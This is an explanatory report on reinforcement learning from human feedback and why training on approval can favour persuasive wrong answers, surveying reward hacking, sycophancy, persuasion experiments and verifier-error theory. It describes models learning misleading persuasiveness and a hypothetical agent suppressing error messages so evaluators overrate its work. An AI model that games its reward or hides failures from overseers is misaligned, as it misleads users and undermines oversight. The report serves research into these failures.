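# Reinforcement learning from human approval and the persuasiveness of wrong answers

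## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. People compare the system's attempts, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, RLHF became a standard step between learning to predict text and public release. Its weakness is that people can only reward what looks right to them. When they cannot fully check an answer, training may teach a model to make its errors convincing rather than avoid them.

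OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with the AI company DeepMind, describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects while people compared short video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which made it look as if it had a grip when it did not. The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. An attempt that happened to put the hand there would have won its comparison, and training reinforces behavior that wins. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, but they left the learning method unchanged. OpenAI describes that method as "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

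### The steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a system in training makes far more attempts than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They then trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used its predictions to score the system's attempts. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of one evaluator's time.

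The same researchers allowed for human error by assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But the robot hand benefited from a mistake that anyone looking through that camera was prone to make, so collecting more comparisons from the same angle would not have removed it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account for language models. It describes how the researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. The researchers therefore started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

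For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because putting nine answers in order yields 36 pairwise comparisons. It is also subjective to a fair degree, and any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting it means adjusting those numbers until they account for the contractors' choices, under the rule

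P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the choices enter the calculation. If a contractor preferred an answer because it was true, and another because it sounded sure of itself, the two choices look identical in the data. Ouyang and colleagues tested such reward models on contractors whose judgements had played no part in the fitting, and the models predicted those choices about 70% of the time, not far below the rate at which contractors agreed among themselves.

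The reward model then replaces the human labellers. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to each of about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping each change small. Developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy, refit the reward model and repeat the process, though most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not PPO.

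A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up producing text unlike anything the contractors ever ranked, where the reward model's numbers mean little. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote it as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, ρ the starting model and π the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from ρ. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start, that answer loses about 3β from its score. Ziegler and colleagues explain that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a small shift towards sounder reasoning and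 an equally small shift towards a more confident tone.

### Three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward. The oracle reward reflects what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. Determining it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is evaluators' judgment of an answer under ordinary conditions, with limited time. The training reward is the number that PPO pushes up, and it is supposed to stand for the other two. It comes from a cheap automatic imitation of the evaluators, usually a reward model.

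In one of their tasks, writing short programs, the oracle reward is whether a program passes every test in a large set, 34 on average. The human reward is the verdict of a student who has ten minutes to read the program and try it out. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so they based the training reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the set, instead of using a reward model.

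The human reward differs from the oracle reward wherever evaluators miss something, as when they saw the robot hand grasp an object that it had not grasped. Ziegler and colleagues found a milder case in text. Their models, trained to summarise articles, became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labelers significantly preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labelers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Instructions can also make the two rewards differ when nobody makes a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care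 about".

The training reward is an imperfect imitation of the human reward. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model learned to summarise by maximising ROUGE, a score that counts words shared with a reference summary, and produced text that people could barely read. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Fresh human judgements help. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels and refitting the reward model throughout training, labelers preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those from a model trained only on labels collected at the start. But refitting brings the training reward closer to the evaluators' judgements, so if the evaluators are wrong, the new reward model learns their errors more faithfully.

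An output can therefore fool a reward model without fooling a person. The unreadable summary scored well, but any reader would have rejected it, which is why Wen and colleagues regard such exploits as less harmful. They are also easier for training to find, because PPO optimises the training reward directly and has no access to the human reward. To mislead people, a policy must learn a habit from the reward model that also works on human readers. Wen and colleagues think this likely enough to test, since a reward model is trained on human choices. If people are susceptible to rhetoric, their choices will favour it, the reward model will score it highly, and a more rhetorical policy will be rated higher by both. They call the result "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, meaning misleading persuasiveness that arises in training without any developer seeking it.

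### Measuring approval and correctness

Telling these possibilities apart requires several measures. Approval is an evaluator's judgement that an answer is correct, or better than another, whether or not it is. Correctness is whether the answer is right by a trusted standard, such as a full set of tests or expert readers with no time limit. The evaluation error rate is the share of all answers that evaluators misjudge in either direction, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct. The verification gap is the difference between how good answers look to evaluators and how good they are, measured here as approval minus correctness.

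The numbers in the table are invented. An evaluator judges 100 answers from a model before RLHF and 100 from each of three versions that RLHF might have produced. The evaluator approves 60% of the original model's answers and 70% of each version's.

| | Before RLHF | Answers improve | Errors better hidden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 40 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Correct but rejected | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
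| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Wrong and rejected | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| Approval | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Correctness | 50% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 25% | 40% | 34% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| Verification gap (points) | +10 | −5 | +20 | +10 |

A developer who tracked only approval could not tell the three versions apart. Measuring correctness as well exposes the version that merely hides its errors, but the problem with the mixed version is harder to detect. That model is more accurate, with 60 right answers instead of 50, and its verification gap is unchanged, yet evaluators now accept 55% of its wrong answers, up from 40%. The gap doesn't reflect this increase because it equals the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number of right answers rejected, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel.

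Approval can also rise while correctness stays flat without the model becoming misleading. Suppose the original model learned to explain its 50 correct answers so clearly that the evaluator accepted all of them, and nothing else changed. Approval would again reach 70%, correctness would stay at 50%, and the false-positive rate would still be 40%. The false-positive rate is therefore the most useful of these measures for judging whether errors have become more convincing. But it can rise even if no single error has become more persuasive. If a model learns to answer easy questions correctly, its remaining errors are on hard ones, where evaluators were always more likely to make mistakes. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. They reported that approval rose with barely any gain in correctness, a finding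 that other researchers have since disputed.

RLHF can also work as intended. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors who flagged these cases could check the answers against the text. When evaluators can't check answers this way, good ratings from the people whose judgements trained the model are weaker evidence that its answers are correct. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers that trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

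### What trains current models

Human approval is now one signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that when the company sets rewards for the models in ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The post says that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides the methods into human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model acting as judge scores the answer on each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan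 and Shao, 2026) sets out a form in which the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

Some developers have moved far from the InstructGPT recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a "minimal set" of human annotations. Other developers still use human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, as does Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes paying crowd workers for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) includes preference data used in reinforcement learning. The Google and Anthropic documents do not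 give the share of training data that comes from human preferences.

A thorough automatic check can match the oracle reward much more closely than a hurried reader does, but an automatic check can also consist of just two simple tests. A model judge can replace the human evaluator, but it can have blind spots of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical perspective, concludes that training on AI feedback raises many of the same concerns as RLHF, because bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the objective the policy learns.

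## What evaluators without expertise approve of

A policy trained on approval learns from evaluators' choices, so it matters what influences those choices besides correctness. Several research groups have studied this without training a model, by looking at which answers people accept or prefer. Most participants were non-expert evaluators, meaning they lacked the knowledge, time or information to tell whether an answer was right. Crowdworkers paid to compare chatbot answers are often in that position, and so is anyone who asks a chatbot about something they don't know.

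### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

People can judge an answer's tone more quickly than its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models either to write authoritatively and persuasively or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, while a baseline had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

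| Tone of the answers | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but at 60 pence for a pair of answers they may not have checked every claim. The researchers' own error rates are rough. They checked about 60 answers in each of five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also knew what the experiment was about. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why crowdworkers found errors in 2% of assertive answers and the researchers found them in 25%.

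Even the errors that crowdworkers noticed had limited influence on overall ratings. In another part of the study, one group marked ten kinds of error while a separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, although being off topic does not make an answer less factually accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and that this impression affects how they judge the details.

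Across all the answers, ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, which could just mean that good answers tend to sound assured. But the ratings followed a similar pattern when the hidden instructions changed the tone directly. Assertive answers got slightly higher quality ratings than the baseline, and cautious ones got the lowest.

### What wins a comparison

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such preferences in data that developers had used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic had recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the rule

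P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

where φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they tie, and α is the weight that the feature carries. This is the same curve that a reward model uses, with a sum of named features in place of a single opaque score. It predicted 71.3% of choices that it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

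Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer evaluators preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. These preferences were mild, since no feature changed the probability that an answer would be preferred by more than about six percentage points. The analysis also used GPT-4 to label which answer was more truthful, so it would have missed any falsehood that both GPT-4 and the human evaluator accepted.

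A preference for agreement is only a problem if the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took this into account in a new analysis of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came when agreement was appropriate. Overly agreeable chatbots, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, agree when they shouldn't. The analysis suggests that human preferences encourage this mistake in some cases but not others, depending on the topic, the user's openness and how developers collected the data.

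### False answers against true ones

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the truth to convincing falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers, who were told not to look anything up, chose between an answer that supported the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to the claim.

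To produce these false answers, the researchers told a model that its goal was to "deceive and fool humans" with subtle arguments. They drew 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The corrections came from the same model with an instruction to refute the claim, and the paper describes no similar selection for them. So the truth usually won even though the procedure favoured the false answers. The truth did less well on the hardest items, but that result is also difficult to interpret because some of those items are debatable. One is the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", and a crowdworker who accepted an argument for it had not clearly made a mistake.

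The reward model used for Claude 2, trained partly on human comparisons, scored the deceptive paragraph higher than a one-line correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. When the correction gave reasons, the model usually scored the correction higher, but it still scored the deceptive paragraph higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested whether readers could spot mistakes that a chatbot had made without being told to deceive. Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run code, but not look up the original question or put it to ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's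 answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The last figure, 77%, is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Someone who ignored correctness would therefore have picked a wrong answer in about 63% of the cases where they preferred ChatGPT. The programmers preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% is around three answers. Overall, they rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2. Asked why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve said that the explanations had seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic made no significant difference to how often people missed errors. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models, but readers'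 trust in a thorough explanation may have changed less.

### What feedback on outcomes changes

The evaluators in these experiments were not told during the task whether their judgments were correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback helps. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and had allowed it to say false things.

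In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participants in the fifth conversation | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
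|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback made people much warier, but 61% of unsure participants still gave in to a chatbot they had just seen fail four times. Some of them would have changed their minds anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would switch by chance, compared with about 3% of confident people.

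Trust in the chatbot started high and dropped when people saw it fail. In a further experiment, a chatbot running on GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers given the same task. A labeller who ranks two answers and moves on to the next pair is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback, though the labeller also sees an alternative answer.

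### Whether the truth has an advantage

False claims can also be harder to defend, which gives people some protection even without feedback. Among people who had no feedback and disagreed with their chatbot in the first four conversations of the experiment with confident participants, arguments for the right answer succeeded 81% of the time and arguments for the wrong answer 48%. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It also mixes up truth with track record, because one chatbot was always right and the other always wrong. When the chatbot gave an answer without arguing for it, the advantage of true answers disappeared, with 25% accepting true answers and 32% accepting false ones. People therefore seem to have responded to weaknesses in the arguments.

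A cleaner comparison uses only the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the chatbot's earlier record did not determine whether it was now arguing for the truth. In these conversations, it persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false answers 71% of the time. The advantage of true answers was much larger among people who were more confident to begin with. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about one percentage point for people whose confidence was 50 out of 100 and 17 points for people at 90. But confidence is an unreliable safeguard against false answers, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong.

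In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth among people who started out unsure. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant, and the standard GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants' belief started at 55 on average, so they had little confidence either way. The results therefore fit Jones and colleagues' finding that the truth's advantage was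 smallest when confidence was low.

Participants in those two studies also gave better ratings to the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the chatbot that argued against, and said it gave them more new information. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the less accurate chatbot. The chatbot that argued for the conspiracy may have benefited from flattering participants' judgement, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, a combined rating favoured the chatbot that argued against the conspiracy, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

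The truth did better on other measures. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case against also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. After a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

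Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims also made a large difference. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. Part of the fall came from the about 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory. In the others it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An evaluator who checked such an answer claim by claim might find nothing wrong and approve it.

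### Choices and the reasons behind them

Evaluators' explanations of their choices may be unreliable, so asking for them may not catch poor judgements. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

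Wu argues that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, so their preferences depend on how the question is asked. But the swaps are better evidence about people's reasons than about their choices, because RLHF records the original choice, which the swap did not alter. Participants also could no longer see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications, and some justifications fitted the answer they had originally picked.

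Participants in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, the source of their answer pairs, only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Individual judgements this noisy reveal very little, but a mild preference that many people share can still show up across thousands of them, as the preference for answers that agree with the user did in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues.

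### From biased judgements to biased training

A bias in human judgement affects training only if the policy sometimes produces answers that appeal to it and the reward favours those answers over the policy's others. The most persuasive falsehoods in these experiments came from models instructed to argue for them. A model asked for correct answers may rarely write anything similar, so training would have little to reinforce. The policy is much more likely to produce an assertive tone by chance, since models already vary in tone and a one-sentence instruction was enough to produce it.

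Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. RLHF may have caused this difference in tone, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation by using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among thousands of answers from a model instructed to deceive. Overall, its choices were more truthful than a random pick. But for the hardest misconceptions, it chose a false answer about 75% of the time, which a selector that always preferred true answers could have reduced to about 25%. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the actual reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but they were already present beforehand, so earlier training probably contributed. Automated measures of sycophancy also do not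 show whether human readers became easier to fool. Testing that requires people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

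## Why training on approval can favour convincing errors

Evaluators' preferences about style are often mild. For example, they might approve of an answer a few percentage points more often when it agrees with the user. Training can turn a mild preference into a large change in what a model writes. The size of the change depends on the reward, how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, and the penalty for drifting from that model.

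### What the optimal policy looks like

Let b be the strength of the drift penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues called β. For a single prompt, training searches for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − b log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, r is the reward and ρ is the starting policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that r(y) − b log(π(y)/ρ(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

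π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) sets out this algebra in full, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. The formula is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

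So training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/b) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With b = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. If its reward is 0.3 higher, the factor is about 20. Correctness helps an answer only by raising its reward, so a confident tone that raises the reward by the same amount helps just as much. An answer that the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training.

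### One starting model, two evaluators

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and 80% of both its correct and its wrong answers are plain while 20% are persuasive. The reward is the probability that an evaluator approves, and b is 0.1. One version of the model trains with an informed evaluator, who partly recognises the truth, and the other with an uninformed evaluator, who responds only to style.

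| Kind of answer | Share before training | Informed evaluator approves | Share after training | Uninformed evaluator approves | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 70% | 50.5% | 40% | 8.3% |
| Correct, persuasive | 10% | 80% | 34.3% | 70% | 41.7% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 40% | 2.5% | 40% | 8.3% |
| Wrong, persuasive | 10% | 70% | 12.6% | 70% | 41.7% |

For instance, persuasive wrong answers start at 0.1 and have a reward of 0.7, so their product is 0.1 × exp(7), or about 110. With the informed evaluator, the four products add up to 868, so persuasive wrong answers make up 12.6% of the total. The next table gives the results using the report's measures, rounded to whole numbers.

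| | Informed, before | Informed, after | Uninformed, before | Uninformed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 59% | 73% | 46% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 65% | 46% | 65% |
| Accepted errors, out of all answers | 23% | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Rejected correct answers, out of all answers | 14% | 22% | 27% | 17% |
| Verification gap (points) | +9 | −12 | −4 | +15 |

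The false-positive rate rises from 46% to 65% in both cases, because the two evaluators react to wrong answers in the same way. But the informed evaluator accepts fewer than half as many errors as before, since the model makes far fewer of them, while the uninformed evaluator accepts more than before. Whether people are misled more often therefore depends on how many errors remain as well as on the false-positive rate.

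The verification gap widens exactly when approval rises by more than correctness. With the informed evaluator, approval rose by 14 points and correctness by 35, so the model went from looking better than it was to looking worse than it was. With the uninformed evaluator, approval rose by 19 points while correctness did not rise.

### When training spreads errors

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule for what the optimal policy amplifies. Let g be any feature of an answer, such as agreement with the user. Then

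average g after training − average g before = Cov( g, exp(r/b) ) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. A feature becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it carry a larger average weight, exp(r/b), than the answers that lack it. Persuasive errors in the example have a weight of about 1,097. The average weight of all answers is 868 with the informed evaluator, so persuasive errors become slightly more common even though errors as a whole become much rarer. With the uninformed evaluator the average is only 263, and persuasive errors multiply fourfold.

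The rule also applies to the verification gap. The amount by which an answer is overrated, g, is its probability of approval if it is wrong, and that probability minus 1 if it is correct. The gap widens when overrated answers tend to carry larger weights.

Harder questions push training towards the uninformed case because evaluators find it harder to tell right from wrong but notice a fluent or confident tone as easily as before. Suppose the informed evaluator's approval of correct answers fell halfway to the uninformed evaluator's, to 55% for plain answers and 75% for persuasive ones. The share of correct answers would then reach only 68%, and accepted errors would barely fall, from 23% to 21% of all answers.

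The starting model also has fewer correct answers for training to amplify. If it were right 5% of the time instead of 50%, training on the original informed evaluator's approval would raise correctness to 23%, but accepted errors would also rise, from 44% of all answers to 50%. An evaluator who can partly recognise the truth can therefore still be misled more often after training.

A weaker drift penalty can even reverse the effect of training on correctness. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average weight. For example, a model's answers might be 50% correct with a reward of 0.7, 49% ordinary errors with a reward of 0.4, and 1% exceptionally convincing errors with a reward of 0.9. Training at b = 0.1 raises correctness to 84%, but training at b = 0.03 lowers it to 6% because most answers become convincing errors. Experimenters have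 measured similar rises and falls as they optimised harder against a reward model.

### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues also trace the bias back to the comparisons that people make. A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Whether it does depends on the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing answer. Strong preferences therefore weigh more than mild ones, and the type of answer people choose more often isn't always the one the reward model favours. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is unusually good. They choose agreement in 54% of cases overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model would on average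 favour correction.

This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly. It also concerns the average reward, which determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception.

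Researchers have tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a model that had not been told whether to agree, and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on questions where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The test supports the link between reward and behaviour, but it involved no human readers, so it could not show whether the selected errors were more convincing.

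### How learning can lower correctness

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it could adjust every answer separately. A neural network can't do that, because the same parameters produce all its answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens during training when the reward is pass or fail. It assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and models training as a smooth climb towards higher reward.

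Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q). It falls while acceptance rises whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

and acceptance is itself increasing. If p rises from 60% to 61% while q rises from 30% to 32%, for example, correctness drops from 42% to about 41.5%. The exponential formula would rule this out. It gives all accepted answers the same weight, right or wrong, so q would stay constant and correctness could only rise.

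Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why q can grow. Wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so their influence grows as they become more common. An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also happen to favour accepted errors even more. In simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

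They also trained a small language model (half a billion parameters) to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had built the task so that copying the hint was an easy way to pass, so the result shows that a collapse is possible, not that it is common.

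Records of the training would not have revealed the collapse. Moya and colleagues prove that prompts, answers, verdicts and even the model's parameters look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because correctness affects them only through the verifier. Accepted answers therefore have to be checked by other means. The proof also holds if a human evaluator replaces the verifier, as long as nothing else in the record bears on correctness. The paper's growth conditions apply less directly to human evaluators, since people also reject correct answers.

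### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a careful expert can misjudge an AI system's work if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI agent did, forms beliefs about the rest, and judges the result by its expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgements of what actually happened. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns to reward how good the agent's work looks to the evaluator.

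In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads a log of its commands. The second installation may fail, and the agent can suppress the error message. If the log doesn't mention that installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough, hiding errors earns more reward than leaving them visible. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes evaluators overestimate its work by more than a reference policy would, and looks better as a result. The definition does not require intent.

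A suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. An evaluator who assumes that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation will reward a version that prints a detailed record, even though the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent makes its work somewhat less useful so that evaluators will not underestimate it.

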